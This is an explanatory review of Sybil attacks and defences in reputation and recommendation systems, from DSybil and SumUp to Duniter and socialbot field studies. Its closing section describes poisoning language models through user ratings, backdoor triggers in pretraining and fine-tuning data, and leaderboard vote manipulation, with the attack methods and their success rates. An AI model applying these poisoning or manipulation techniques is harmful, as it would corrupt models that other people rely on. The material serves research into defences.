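| 3 | Good | The Sybils | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 4 | Bad | The Sybils | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 5 | Good | Eva | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

On day 3, the Sybils gained trust by voting for a good story that DSybil happened to pick. On day 4, they used that trust to make Alice read a bad one. This reduced their total trust to 0.8, so they can't do it again without first voting for another good story.

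Eva gained nothing on day 2, although her vote was honest and correct. An attacker can cause this by adding Sybil votes to the stories that honest people vote for, so that each story qualifies and the honest voters never gain trust. Yu and colleagues call this a choking attack. Alice still gets good stories while the attack lasts.

### The worst-case guarantee

Yu and colleagues prove a limit on the number of bad items that Alice can expect to receive over her whole time using DSybil, whatever the attacker does:

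((1 + 2p)/(p × f)) × D × log₂(4(W + M))

The logarithm is rounded up. Here p is the share of items that are good, M is the largest number of Sybils that vote for any one item, and W is the largest number of honest people who do. D is the smallest number of honest voters with Alice's taste who have together voted for a share f of the good items.

The logarithm comes from the doubling in the second rule. If Eva is the only newcomer to vote for a good story that DSybil picked at random, her trust starts at 1, and her vote alone can get the next story recommended. If 1,000 Sybils vote for the story too, her trust starts at about 0.001 and has to double ten times to reach 1. With a million Sybils, it has to double 20 times. DSybil makes little use of Eva's votes in the meantime, which is the loss to honest newcomers that Resnick and Sami described.

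Each doubling requires Alice to find one of Eva's good stories by chance, and she will read some bad ones in the meantime. The formula includes D because several people like Eva may each have to gain trust this way. The Sybils gain trust too, but they lose at least half a point for each bad story they get recommended.

The 2 in the formula should apparently be a 3, because the proof counts the newcomers' 0.5 points only once, although the second rule doubles them. If half the items are good, this correction raises the limit by a quarter, but the limit still grows just as slowly with the number of Sybils.

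Yu and colleagues also prove that no other method can do fundamentally better. If half the items are good, an attacker can make any method recommend at least about ½ × D × log₂ M bad items. Some harmless-looking changes would make DSybil much worse. For example, if it rewarded every correct vote, a million Sybils could each gain a full point by voting for popular stories. Each Sybil's vote would then be enough to get a bad story recommended, for a total of about a million bad recommendations.

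### Why DSybil needs a few very active voters

The guarantee is only useful if D is small, meaning that a handful of people have between them voted for most of the good items. Yu and colleagues checked this with a year of Digg votes from about 497,000 users on 36,103 stories. They assumed that one user in 100 shared Alice's taste. Fewer than five of these users were enough to cover 60% of the stories.

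This is possible because activity on Digg was heavy-tailed, meaning that most people voted rarely but a few voted a great deal. If everybody had cast the same number of votes, about 90 each, covering 60% of the stories would have taken at least 240 people, and the limit on bad recommendations would have been about 50 times as high. D stayed at around five when Yu and colleagues removed the 100 most active voters, so the result didn't depend on a few exceptional users. They found similar heavy-tailed patterns in four other datasets, including film ratings from Netflix.

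DSybil therefore also benefits more from honest people who keep voting for a long time than from a larger number of them. If each person casts twice as many votes over their lifetime, D and the limit both fall by about half. Doubling the number of honest people without changing how they vote hardly reduces the limit.

The Digg data didn't show which users had similar tastes, so Yu and colleagues picked users at random to stand in for like-minded ones. Real people with similar tastes probably vote for many of the same stories, so covering 60% could take more users.

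### What the guarantee means for a reader and for a diner

Yu and colleagues calculated the limit for a user, Alice, who reads 20 stories a day from a set of 200, half of them bad. Even with 10 billion Sybils voting for each story, at most about 12% of what she reads would be bad, or about 15% with the corrected formula. An average story had only 1,239 honest votes, about 12 of them from people with her taste. If the attack began after she had used DSybil for a day, the published limit would fall to about 6%, and after a month to about 4%, because some honest voters would already have earned her trust. These limits come from the formula, not from tests with real attackers.

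DSybil still needs a limit on the number of Sybils per item, but the limit can be very loose. Yu and colleagues suggest requiring every account to solve a one-minute computing puzzle each week once any item gets more than a billion votes. An attacker would then need about a million hijacked computers to cast 10 billion votes. Puzzles are enough here, even though they can't keep fake accounts out, because ten times as many Sybils add only three or four to the logarithm.

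Yu and colleagues argue that limits from a trust graph are too loose for recommendations, because few people vote on any one item. Suppose everybody has ten links and 1% of users vote on a story. An attacker who takes over one account in 1,000 then has about as many attack edges as there are honest voters, so even under SumUp's limit the attacker could cast about as many votes as they do. DSybil also treats bribed voters as Sybils. Bribing one person who shares the taste of the user receiving recommendations has the same effect as adding one Sybil, unless that person was one of the few whose votes cover most of the good items.

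But the guarantee limits the total number of bad recommendations, so it helps only people who use the system a lot. With half the items good, five voters covering 60% of them and 10 billion Sybils, the published formula allows 1,200 bad recommendations. Someone who reads 20 stories a day would reach 1,200 stories in two months, but someone who chooses one restaurant a week would take 23 years, so the limit gives them no practical protection.

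DSybil also can't handle five-star ratings. It learns from one person's reactions and makes recommendations to that person, rather than producing a public score.

### Agreement between people who usually disagree

A site that needs one public result can look for agreement between people who usually disagree. Community Notes does this on X, where users write notes on posts and rate one another's notes. According to Prost, it uses matrix factorization, a method of finding patterns in a table of ratings, to separate the raters' viewpoints from their shared appreciation of a note. It can infer these viewpoints from the ratings, so it doesn't need a trust graph.

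In a simplified version, suppose 900 raters belong to one camp and 100 to another. The first note is helpful to 90% of the large camp and nobody in the small one, which is 81% of all raters. The second note is helpful to 60% of each camp. The first note wins a simple count, but if both camps have equal weight, the second wins by 60% to 45%.

This also protects the second note against Sybils that all rate like the large camp. Even 10,000 of them couldn't lift the first note above 50%. But an attacker could have 900 Sybils rate other notes the way the small camp does, then rate the first note as helpful. They would make up 90% of the small camp, so the first note would appear to have support from both sides. Prost recognizes this risk in his own system, where Sybils can pose as members of an outside group.

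Looking for agreement across camps therefore makes an attack harder, but it doesn't limit how much influence an attacker can gain by adding accounts. Community Notes also relies on X's control over accounts and on filtering out some raters.

### Scoring an account by its weakest signal

Prost designed his system, MagMell, for scientific publishing on a network with no central publisher, but hasn't built it. It uses several signals, including support from different communities, how much recognition an author's papers receive, how trustworthy the people citing them are, and whether authors tend to cite one another. An author's score is roughly the lowest of these signals, so a high value on one can't make up for a low value on another.

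The idea comes from combining drugs in medicine, where a virus that becomes resistant to one drug can still be held back by the others. Prost wants signals where cheating on one makes a user do worse on another.

Suppose an author has 40 points for citations and 60 for the trustworthiness of the people citing them. Each citation from a Sybil adds three points for citations and takes two from trustworthiness. If the score is the average of the two, every fake citation raises it by half a point, so the attacker gains by adding more. If the score is the lower of the two, it rises from 40 to 52 after four fake citations and then starts to fall.

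Prost proves a general version of this for a model in which each fake action always changes the signals by the same amounts. There are two possibilities:

- If some combination of fake actions raises every signal by more than it costs, the attacker can gain without limit in the model. Taking the lowest signal doesn't prevent this.
- If no such combination exists, the attacker's net gain can't exceed the gap between the author's highest and lowest honest signals. In the example, this gap is 20 points, and the attacker gained 12.

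In the second case, there is always a way to weight the signals so that no fake action produces a net gain. In the example, weights of 40% for citations and 60% for trustworthiness make the gain and loss from each fake citation cancel out. A designer who used an average would have to know these weights, while using the lowest signal gives protection without them.

But the first few fake citations still benefit the author if they cost nothing. If an author has a single weakest signal, preventing this requires every fake action to cost at least as much as it adds to that signal. In the example, each fake citation would have to cost three points. Prost estimates that the required cost is highest for newcomers, because they have few real citations and each fake one makes a larger difference. He doesn't claim that MagMell's signals and costs meet the conditions.

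### What MagMell gains and what honest authors lose

Prost used artificial data to test three kinds of author. The figures below are the changes in rank, in percentage points, for two of these kinds after they received citations from Sybils. The figures don't include the cost of the attack.

| Author | Citations from Sybils | Lowest signal | Average of all signals | Recognition only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
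| Established | 20 | −50 | +1 | +5 |
| Established | 400 | −59 | +16 | +34 |
| Newcomer | 20 | −60 | +15 | +16 |
| Newcomer | 400 | −62 | +42 | +39 |

The attack fails under MagMell because the Sybils' citations reduce the trustworthiness signal. MagMell calculates this signal with short random walks from trusted seeds, so its defense against Sybils still uses a trust graph. Prost assumed that the Sybils would receive little trust from the seeds. With many attack edges, their citations would reduce the signal less. Smaller attacks of another kind did work, with five computer-generated papers raising an author's rank by one to three points.

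Some of MagMell's signals are meant only to catch abnormal behavior, and they flag the worst 2% of accounts. They miss most members of a large group, because those members are part of the population they are compared with and most fall outside the worst 2%. In another simulation, 5% of authors supported one another's papers. They ranked 45 points higher than their work deserved without these signals and 34 points higher with them. Adding a fixed threshold for how often authors may return citations put them 27 points lower than they deserved.

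The checks also harm honest authors. Without an attack, the lowest-signal score reached 0.51 on a scale where 1 means the ranking perfectly matches authors' true quality, while the average reached 0.62. A check meant for cheats lowered the scores of about 7% of honest authors, and half of these lost about 37 points of rank or more. The checks most affect people with unusual but legitimate habits, such as fast readers. MagMell would send 9.5% of them to a human reviewer, compared with 3.5% of other honest authors.

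A geometric mean, which multiplies the signals together before taking a root, may work better than taking the lowest signal. It also lowered the attackers' ranks in every attack in this comparison, and it ranked honest authors slightly better, at 0.57. Prost says both approaches need testing against attackers who combine several methods.

MagMell doesn't remove the advantage of starting again under a new name. In the simulations, 23% of honest accounts would have ranked higher with a new identity. To make new identities harder to get, Prost wants existing members to vouch for newcomers and lose some of their own reputation if a newcomer turns out to be a Sybil.

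### A small weight for each new account

*Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) proposes rules for AI agents that maintain a shared knowledge base. The agents vote on whether to accept each contribution. An agent's vote has more weight if the agent has a good track record and is supported by trusted agents. Every new agent gets the same small minimum weight.

Johnson argues that an attacker with m fake agents gains at most about m times this minimum. This limits the influence of each account but not the attacker's total, which he acknowledges can exceed the influence of trusted agents because creating another agent costs almost nothing. With a minimum of 0.01, for example, 10,000 fake agents would outvote 50 trusted agents with a weight of 1 each. The rules also cap each agent's weight, but he concedes that an attacker can get around the cap by spreading influence over many agents.

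The rules are inconsistent on this point, because they also bar new agents from reviewing contributions. If that means new agents can't vote, an attacker first has to get each fake agent promoted by making useful contributions. This would slow the attack, but the attacker could still gain more influence by getting more agents promoted.

In Johnson's simulations, 82.6% of the contributions accepted by the rules were good, compared with 79.1% under a simple majority vote, and the advantage was larger when more agents were dishonest. But the population was fixed at 100 agents, so the simulations didn't test what happens when an attacker keeps adding agents.

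A fixed total weight shared by all newcomers would avoid the problem. If the new agents voting on a contribution shared a weight of 1, then 10,000 fake agents would have a combined weight of at most 1. DSybil similarly divides 0.5 points among the newcomers who voted for an item. But honest newcomers share the same total, so the more fake agents there are, the less each honest newcomer's vote counts.

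## Are links from honest users really hard for an attacker to obtain?

The limits that SumUp and MeritRank set are useful only if attackers struggle to get links and endorsements from honest people. Two 2011 studies of large social networks found that fake accounts could make friends easily.

### 102 fake users on Facebook

*The Socialbot Network*, by Boshmaf, Muslukhov and colleagues, describes an eight-week study in which software controlled 102 fake accounts on Facebook. The accounts had realistic profiles and posted random quotations as status updates. The people they contacted didn't know they were being studied. The university's ethics board had approved the study, and the team deleted the data afterwards.

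Each account sent 25 friend requests a day. They first contacted 5,053 random users, of whom 19.3% accepted. People who already had many friends were more likely to accept. Over the next six weeks, the accounts contacted 3,517 friends of their new friends, and 54.6% accepted. The acceptance rate rose with the number of mutual friends, to as much as 80%.

In total, users accepted 3,055 of the 8,570 requests, or about 30 per fake account. (The figures for the two phases add up to only 2,897, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.) Facebook blocked 20 of the accounts, all after users reported them as spam.

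If a site used these friendships as its trust graph, SumUp's pruning would leave most accounts with no more than three incoming links, so the 102 accounts would keep about 306 of their 3,055 attack edges. With enough Sybils behind them, they could get about 306 votes counted on every object. To use all 3,055 friendships, an attacker would have to spread them over about 1,000 accounts.

### Sybils with 155 honest friends each

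The Facebook accounts belonged to researchers, but *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (Yang, Wilson and colleagues, 2011) studied real attackers on Renren, then China's largest social network, with 120 million users. Renren supplied data on about 660,000 Sybils that it had caught and banned. Many Sybils on the site existed to spread advertising.

Yang and colleagues first compared 1,000 Sybils with 1,000 normal accounts. On average, people accepted 26% of the Sybils' friend requests and 79% of normal users' requests. An attacker could make up for the lower rate by sending about three times as many requests as an honest user for each new friend, which is easy for software.

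About 80% of the banned Sybils had no link to any other Sybil. Most of the rest were in one group of 63,541 accounts, which had 134,941 links to one another and 9.8 million attack edges, or about 155 honest friends per Sybil. The links between Sybils seem to have been accidental, because the attackers' software looked for popular users to befriend and successful Sybils were popular.

Yang and colleagues conclude that existing defences, including SumUp, were unlikely to work on such networks. They treat SumUp as a way of finding tight clusters of Sybils, which isn't quite right, because it isn't designed to find Sybils. But it would still have done little here, because a limit of one vote per attack edge restricts an attacker only if the Sybils outnumber the attack edges. Each Sybil in the large group had one vote and about 155 attack edges, or three after pruning, so the limit would not have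 excluded most of their votes.

The attackers' preference for popular users is a further problem for SumUp, because such users are likely to be close to any collector.

Other networks have looked more like the ones the theory assumes. *SoK*, a 2013 review by Alvisi, Clement and colleagues, mentions that a detector called SybilRank found large clusters of Sybils on the social network Tuenti, with few links to honest users. Some of Tuenti's remaining accounts were also Sybils, but the company didn't disclose how many. The Tuenti and Renren studies describe only detected Sybils.

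### Why filters fail suddenly and limits fail gradually

A graph-based filter looks for a bottleneck between honest users and Sybils. Researchers measure bottlenecks by conductance, the share of a group's links that lead outside it. A network's conductance is the lowest conductance of any group with up to half of the links. If there are few attack edges, the Sybils form a group with very low conductance, and the filter can find them.

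Alvisi and colleagues calculated how many attack edges it takes to hide this bottleneck. They used a network of 63,392 Facebook users in New Orleans with 816,886 friendships. Their simulated attacker made an exact copy of the network out of Sybils and sent 816,886 friend requests to honest users, about 13 per Sybil. These are the results for two acceptance rates:

| Requests accepted | Attack edges | Estimated conductance |
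|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 0.020 |
| 1% | 8,119 | 0.005 |
| 10% | 81,434 | 0.020 |

At an acceptance rate of 1%, there was a clear bottleneck, and SybilLimit worked very well. In tests with rates between 1% and 10%, SybilLimit got worse quickly as the rate rose. At 10%, conductance was back to its level before the attack. The fake accounts on Facebook and Renren had acceptance rates of at least 19%.

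Alvisi and colleagues also simulated an attack like the one on Renren, with isolated Sybils that each had many honest friends. They measured how often five methods ranked a random honest user above a random Sybil. The methods did so between 34% and 49% of the time, all worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Gatekeeper, the system from Tran's thesis, did best.

One of the five was based on personalized PageRank, which is also one of MeritRank's scores, and it reached 37%. The result doesn't apply directly to MeritRank, because the tested method used much longer random walks, divided each score by the account's number of links, and worked on friendships instead of feedback. But random walks can't detect when an honest person was wrong to accept a friend, even with transitivity decay.

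Filters also have trouble when there are few attack edges, because honest networks have bottlenecks of their own. Alvisi and colleagues cite measurements in which Mohaisen and others found that social networks are not fast mixing. A random walk on a fast-mixing network needs only a few steps to end up almost anywhere, but on many real networks it tends to stay inside one community for a long time. This is less of a problem for SumUp, which still counted most honest votes in tests on real networks.

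Defenders of tolerance schemes can reply that a limit fails more gradually than a filter. Viswanath and colleagues argue that tolerance schemes degrade gracefully when they are wrong about a user. SumUp's protection also weakens gradually, because its limit rises in proportion to the number of attack edges.

In the restaurant example, if SumUp counts all 400 customers' ratings, 50 attack edges let the owner raise the average from 2.00 to 2.33, and 500 let the owner raise it to 3.67. Without any limit, the average reached 4.1.

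The reply is correct, but it helps only while attack edges are rare compared with honest voters. If strangers accepted requests at the rate they did on Facebook, the owner could get 500 attack edges in a day with about 200 fake accounts, even allowing for SumUp's pruning. The verification codes for those accounts would cost about $52 at the US price. SumUp would still limit the owner to about one vote per attack edge, but the restaurant's rating would be wrong by more than a star and a half.

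### Links that attackers can't ask for

Accepting a friend request takes one click and doesn't necessarily mean the person trusts the sender. A site can use a stricter test for the links in its trust graph.

Viswanath and colleagues suggest that only the person who receives a request should gain credit from the new link. An attacker then gains nothing by sending thousands of requests and has to wait for honest people to send them. Some did so on Facebook, where the 102 fake accounts received 331 friend requests. If only these links had counted, the accounts would have had at most about a tenth as many attack edges. But honest newcomers usually have to send the first requests themselves, so they would start with no credit.

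The site can also detect fake accounts from the friend requests that people turn down, which attackers can't easily hide. Yang and colleagues built a detector that measured how many requests an account sent, how many people accepted, and whether the account's friends knew one another. A simple version with fixed thresholds caught 98.7% of the Sybils in their sample and wrongly flagged 0.5% of normal users. Between August 2010 and February 2011, Renren used an adaptive version to find and ban about 100,000 Sybils.

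These figures may be too optimistic, because Renren had already caught the Sybils in the sample by other means. An error rate of 0.5% would also affect 600,000 people on a network of 120 million.

Alvisi and colleagues point out that attackers can raise their acceptance rate by sending requests to their own Sybils. Suppose honest users accept one request in ten, and the site flags any account with a rate below 50%. A Sybil that sends ten requests to honest users gets one friend. If it also sends eight requests to other Sybils, people and Sybils together have accepted nine out of 18, which is just enough. (Alvisi and colleagues say that seven links to Sybils are enough, but this gives only eight out of 17.)

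They see an advantage in this because the attacker now has to build a dense cluster of Sybils with relatively few attack edges, which graph-based filters are good at finding. SumUp gains less, since its limit depends on the total number of attack edges, and the attacker can add links between Sybils with almost no effort. The attacker can get as many attack edges as before, but they make up a smaller share of each account's links. A cap on how many requests an account may send would help SumUp more, because the attacker would then need more accounts or more time.

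### Duniter and the price of a certification

Duniter is software for running cryptocurrencies that give every member a regular income, so a person with several accounts would be paid several times. To prevent this, members certify one another. They agree to a licence that allows them to certify only people they know well enough. Isenmann (2025), in *Analysis of the Sybil defense of Duniter-based cryptocurrencies*, calculates how many fake members a group of dishonest members could create.

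The first of these currencies, Ğ1, had 2,590 members in April 2020. It uses these rules:

- A new member needs certifications from at least five existing members.
- Nobody can give more than 100 certifications, or more than one every five days.
- Every member must be within five steps of at least 80% of the referent members, who are the well-connected ones.

Isenmann proves that the number of fake members within k steps of the attackers can't exceed

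c × ((Δ − δ + 1)^k − 1)/(Δ − δ)

Here c is the number of certifications the attackers can still give, Δ is the most one member can give, and δ is the number a newcomer needs. In Ğ1, Δ is 100 and δ is 5.

Suppose five members decide to cheat and none of them has certified anybody yet, so c is 500. Every fake member needs at least one certification from somebody a step closer to the attackers. The first step can therefore have at most 500 fake members. The other four certifications can come from fake members at the same distance. Each fake member can give 100 certifications, and if four of them go to others at its own distance, 96 are left for the next step. The number of fake members can then grow by a factor of 96 with each step:

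| Steps from the attackers | New fake members | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 |
| 2 | 48,000 | 48,500 |
| 3 | 4,608,000 | 4,656,500 |
| 4 | about 442 million | about 447 million |
| 5 | about 42.5 billion | about 42.9 billion |

Isenmann gives a worst case of about 20 billion but doesn't say how many certifications the attackers have left. Half of the 500 would give roughly that number. Either figure is larger than the world's population, so the rules for counting certifications offer almost no guarantee by themselves.

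The total is so high because a fake member can certify others just as an honest member can. Five people need to break the licence only a few hundred times, because their fake members can then certify more fake members. In SumUp, 500 attack edges would usually carry about 500 votes, because Sybils can't add capacity to the links from honest users. Making links from honest users hard to obtain therefore isn't enough if the system lets Sybils create links that count just as much.

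In practice, the distance rule stops most attacks much earlier. Isenmann tested a simple strategy on Ğ1's real network, using 100,000 random groups of five members. The five attackers certify as many fake members as they can, then every five fake members certify another 100, and so on until the newest ones are too far from the referent members. A typical group could create about 100 fake members, and a few could create about 1,500. Isenmann describes the strategy as inefficient, so a cleverer group could probably create more.

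The waiting time also slows attackers down. If each of the five can certify only one member every five days, they need well over a year to certify 100 fake members. Isenmann's model ignores this delay, as well as the rule that removes members who are no longer close enough to the referent members. He warns that attackers could use this rule to remove honest members by creating so many fake referents that real people no longer meet the requirement.

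Any rule that slows attackers also slows honest members, because five honest members who want to introduce new people look exactly like five attackers. Under these protections, a newcomer who knows only four members can't join at all. That may be acceptable for a currency that pays each member an income, but few people would look for five sponsors in order to rate a restaurant.

### Accounts that can hold a conversation

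The studies from 2011 tested fake accounts that could hardly communicate. *Graph-Based Fake Account Detection* (Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan, 2025), a survey of more recent research, notes that generative AI can now produce realistic profile pictures, biographies and posts. It still considers the network of links a good way to find fake accounts. An attacker can write anything in a profile, but the person who receives a friend request decides whether to accept it.

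However, people make that decision partly by looking at the profile and the posts. If AI makes those more convincing, it should also make links easier to get. In the Facebook experiment, a little realism may have helped fake accounts avoid being blocked. The researchers first ran a pilot study with 15 accounts that posted no status updates and didn't start out as friends with one another. Facebook blocked 93% of them. In the main experiment, the accounts posted updates and started out with one another as friends, and Facebook blocked only 20%. The pilot was small and two things changed at once, so the comparison is only suggestive.

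A fake account run by a language model can do more than post random quotations: it can answer questions, remember earlier conversations and take part in a group for months. Such accounts could have higher acceptance rates than those measured in 2011, although people may also have become more suspicious of strangers online.

MeritRank requires an attacker to do something useful to earn a link, but this is less of an obstacle if a language model can write helpful answers with little effort from the attacker. One person can then earn endorsements with many accounts. MeritRank counts this as honest work, so an attacker who earns ten times as much reputation this way can also gain ten times as much from Sybils.

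The community does get useful answers in return, but the attacker can later do harm by using the reputation to take money from the treasury or to promote something that members wouldn't otherwise support. MeritRank has no negative feedback that would let members respond quickly.

Attackers can also take over accounts that already have honest friends. Boshmaf and colleagues mention Koobface, a network of infected computers that used people's real social media accounts to spread malicious links. Whether an attacker hijacks, buys or rents an account, all the links from the owner's friends become attack edges in the trust graph at once, even though none of those friends has made a mistake. The average Facebook user had about 130 friends at the time of the experiment. SumUp's pruning would reduce most such accounts to three attack edges, so an attacker would gain much more by taking over many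 accounts than one popular account.

### What honest people with few links lose

Stricter rules for links make it harder for attackers to gain influence, but they take influence away from honest people too. The effect can be large. SybilLimit and similar filters work properly only after repeatedly removing every account with fewer than five links. Alvisi and colleagues applied this step to four networks in which they assumed that everybody was honest:

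| Network | Accounts before | Accounts after | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook users in New Orleans | 63,392 | 40,757 | 36% |
| Authors of computer science papers | 718,115 | 191,172 | 73% |
| Epinions, a product review site | 26,588 | 5,624 | 79% |
| Wikipedia discussions | 92,117 | 13,069 | 86% |

SumUp and MeritRank don't remove these accounts, but most of them would have less influence than well-connected ones.

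A minority can lose influence even if its members are well connected to one another. Suppose 200 people share a language that few others speak, and people outside the group have made ten links to its members. All 200 vote on an article, along with 2,000 other people. If SumUp starts from a collector outside the group, it might count 1,800 of the other votes but only about ten of the minority's, just as it would if the 200 were Sybils behind ten attack edges. The minority would then cast 9% of all votes but supply less than 1% of those counted.

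In an email system, the example Viswanath and colleagues use, a tolerance scheme would at worst limit how fast a poorly connected person could send messages. A delayed email still arrives, but a vote that SumUp leaves out has no effect on the result. If the same people are poorly connected on every article, their votes are left out repeatedly.

Letting each user be their own collector helps, because members of the minority then see totals that reflect their own community. But users no longer all see the same result. Prost cites research by Massa and Avesani, who found that many Epinions users were controversial, trusted by some people but not by others. They describe the choice between global and personal scores as a balance between the tyranny of the majority and echo chambers.

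A site that needs one public result could instead use several trusted accounts in different communities and combine their totals. SybilRank's designers proposed using several such accounts, or seeds. Alvisi and colleagues call the results encouraging but warn that a few seeds may be close to Sybils and could push those Sybils to the top of the combined ranking. A trusted account in a small community gives its members more influence, which gives attackers a reason to befriend them.

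## What damage can dishonest raters do to an AI system?

If a developer trains a chatbot on user ratings, a fake rating of one answer can change what the chatbot later tells other people, whereas a fake vote on a news story can only move that story up a ranking. How much harm a fake rating does depends on who can rate and what the developer does with the ratings.

### Who gets to rate AI models

Many ratings come from people that a developer or its contractors pay to compare answers. A stranger can't simply open 1,000 rater accounts, but could apply for the job. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) mentions that attackers could infiltrate the contractors who supply training data, but adds that researchers know less about how practical this would be than about attacks through public web pages.

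Ordinary users also rate answers, usually with a thumbs up or down, and anyone who can open an account can take part. According to *LLM Hypnosis*, an MIT study (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), developers often train on this feedback as well as on the work of paid raters. OpenAI has confirmed that it did so for a ChatGPT update in 2025. Much less is public about how developers filter and weight these ratings, or whether any of this had changed by 2026.

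Public leaderboards rank models by visitors' votes. The best known is Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena. Its votes matter even if nobody trains on them, because the rankings affect which models people use and which companies get funding (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026, *Leaderboard Hacking*).

### Teaching a model a falsehood with thumbs up

Hillel and colleagues studied an attacker who, like an ordinary user, can write any prompt and rate the answer but can't write the answer. The attacker can therefore reward a falsehood only after the model produces it. The attacker uses prompts that make the model about equally likely to give a true or a false answer, then gives the false answers a thumbs up. If the model were already certain to give the false answer, rewarding it would teach the model very little.

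The study used two open models, each with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns), which is small by current standards. The main results are for one of them, Zephyr. Its training set contained 2,000 examples, of which 200, or 10%, were poisoned. After training, Zephyr gave the attacker's answer this often:

| What the attacker promoted | Multiple-choice questions | Open questions |
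|---|---|---|
| An animal that doesn't exist | 65%, up from 5% | No lasting effect |
| False financial news | 81%, up from 34% | No lasting effect |
| Code with a security flaw | 53% | 60% |

Zephyr's score on a short test of general knowledge stayed at around 60%, close to its 63% before training. A developer who checked only such tests would probably have missed the attack.

The results for open questions are more relevant to a chatbot, because users rarely offer it two answers to choose from. On these questions, the model didn't learn the false facts even when 2,000 of 5,000 training examples were poisoned. When 5,000 of 10,000 were poisoned, it repeated the falsehood in 16% of its answers. An attacker who has to supply half of all the ratings to achieve this isn't much of a threat to a popular chatbot.

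The insecure code is more worrying. The flaw was a setting that stops a program from checking whether it has connected to the genuine website. Hillel and colleagues suggest that this attack worked better because the model could already write such code and training only had to make it more likely to do so, whereas the false facts contradicted its earlier training.

The training method also made a large difference. The main tests used KTO, which learns from individual thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Hillel and colleagues repeated the invented-animal test with DPO, which learns from pairs of answers in which a rater preferred one. They report an effect of 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open ones. They call this comparable with KTO, but under KTO the same attack had an effect of 51% to 65% on multiple-choice questions, depending on the prompts.

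Hillel and colleagues also tried the prompts on GPT-5, a far more capable model, which gave the attacker's answer 43% of the time. A stronger model can therefore produce the answers the attacker wants to reward. They did not train GPT-5 on the ratings, so the test doesn't show whether it would have learned the falsehood.

### One user is enough

One person could carry out any of these attacks without fake accounts. At one rating a minute, submitting 200 poisoned ratings would take less than three and a half hours. But the researchers put the examples directly into a training set, so they didn't test whether 200 ratings from one account would get past a developer's filters.

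Sybils would let an attacker submit more ratings and hide them better. If a developer used at most ten ratings from each account, an attacker would need 20 accounts to get 200 ratings used, and the verification codes for them would cost $5.20 at the US price. Spreading the ratings out also makes them harder to notice. Twenty accounts that each praise the same invented animal ten times, among ratings of other answers, look much less odd than one account that praises it 200 times.

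### Does the number of poisoned examples matter, or their share?

Collecting more honest ratings helps protect a model only if the number of ratings an attacker needs grows with the total. If changing the model took 1% of the ratings, an attacker would need 10,000 out of every million, but if 250 were enough at any scale, more honest ratings wouldn't help. This difference matters for a limit like SumUp's, which applies to the number of an attacker's votes and not to their share.

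Souly and colleagues found that the number matters most in two other kinds of training. The first was pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, and hid documents in the training text that taught the models to produce gibberish whenever a certain trigger phrase appeared. Such a hidden response is called a backdoor.

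The backdoor worked in models of every size tested when the training data included 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents were enough even for the largest model, which had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

The second kind was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The backdoor in this case made the model comply with harmful requests. Souly and colleagues varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and how well the backdoor worked still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

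Clean data probably does little against a backdoor, because the trigger phrase appears only in the attacker's examples and nothing in the clean data contradicts them. It could help more when an attacker promotes a falsehood in answers to a common question, since honest users may give that falsehood a thumbs down.

Neither experiment used preference data, and later work hasn't settled whether the finding applies to such data. The best evidence that it does comes from Hillel and colleagues' test with false financial news. When they mixed 100 poisoned ratings with 10,000 honest ones, the model chose the false headline 73% of the time, not far below the 81% it reached when 10% of the ratings were poisoned. But the test covered one topic and used multiple-choice questions, and 10,000 ratings is a small set for a large developer.

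Other studies report only the share of data that was poisoned. *GREAT* (2025) sums up earlier research as showing that poisoning 1% to 5% of the preference data could be enough for an attack to work. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, found that the share needed depends on how the developer uses the data. They planted a backdoor by swapping the preferred and rejected answers wherever a trigger phrase appeared in the prompt, which takes more control than an ordinary user has. Under DPO, poisoning 2% of the pairs was enough for the backdoor to work every time. When the developer instead trained a separate reward model, even 5% had no meaningful effect.

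Sanderson and colleagues also poisoned the fine-tuning data that the model had learned from earlier. This attack alone also seemed to fail, because the backdoor almost never worked after honest preference training. But that training had only deactivated the backdoor, and it worked again when they combined the two attacks. A developer who tested each dataset separately could therefore conclude that both were safe. The researchers used about 90 poisoned fine-tuning examples, or 2% of the 4,500 that taught the model to refuse harmful requests, though about 23 worked similarly well on the smallest model they tested.

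Even when a model learns the attacker's preference, it may not generate the answers the attacker wants. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports a test in which 10% of the pairs used for DPO were poisoned. In both models tested, the share of poisoned pairs in which the attacker's answer ranked higher rose from under 7% before training to over 98% afterwards. Yet the attack had only limited success on new prompts. One possible explanation is that DPO teaches a model to rank one answer above another, which doesn't necessarily make the higher-ranked answer likely, as hundreds of other answers could still be more likely. That would also help explain why the false facts in Hillel and colleagues' study were so much more effective on multiple-choice questions than on open ones.

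Each vote on a news story adds one to a total, so limiting the number of votes also limits their effect. Ratings used in training have no such fixed effect. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) says that preference labels influence a model less directly, and in ways that are harder to predict, than the numerical rewards used in other kinds of reinforcement learning.

Someone with many accounts might also do more damage by posting comments than by rating answers. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimate that an attacker who tries to comment on a random web page has a 0.13% chance of getting the comment into a model's pretraining data. Most attempts fail because only 3.4% of pages have comments. Getting 250 poisoned documents into the data would take about 190,000 random pages, or a little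 over 6,000 pages already known to have comments. In their experiments, however, later fine-tuning on clean examples removed much of the poisoning's effect, especially in the larger models.

### Votes on Chatbot Arena

A visitor to Chatbot Arena enters a prompt, sees answers from two randomly chosen models without their names, and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives the chance that one model beats another as

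e^a / (e^a + e^b)

where a and b are the two models' scores. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of one point means 73%. The site chooses the scores that best fit all the votes.

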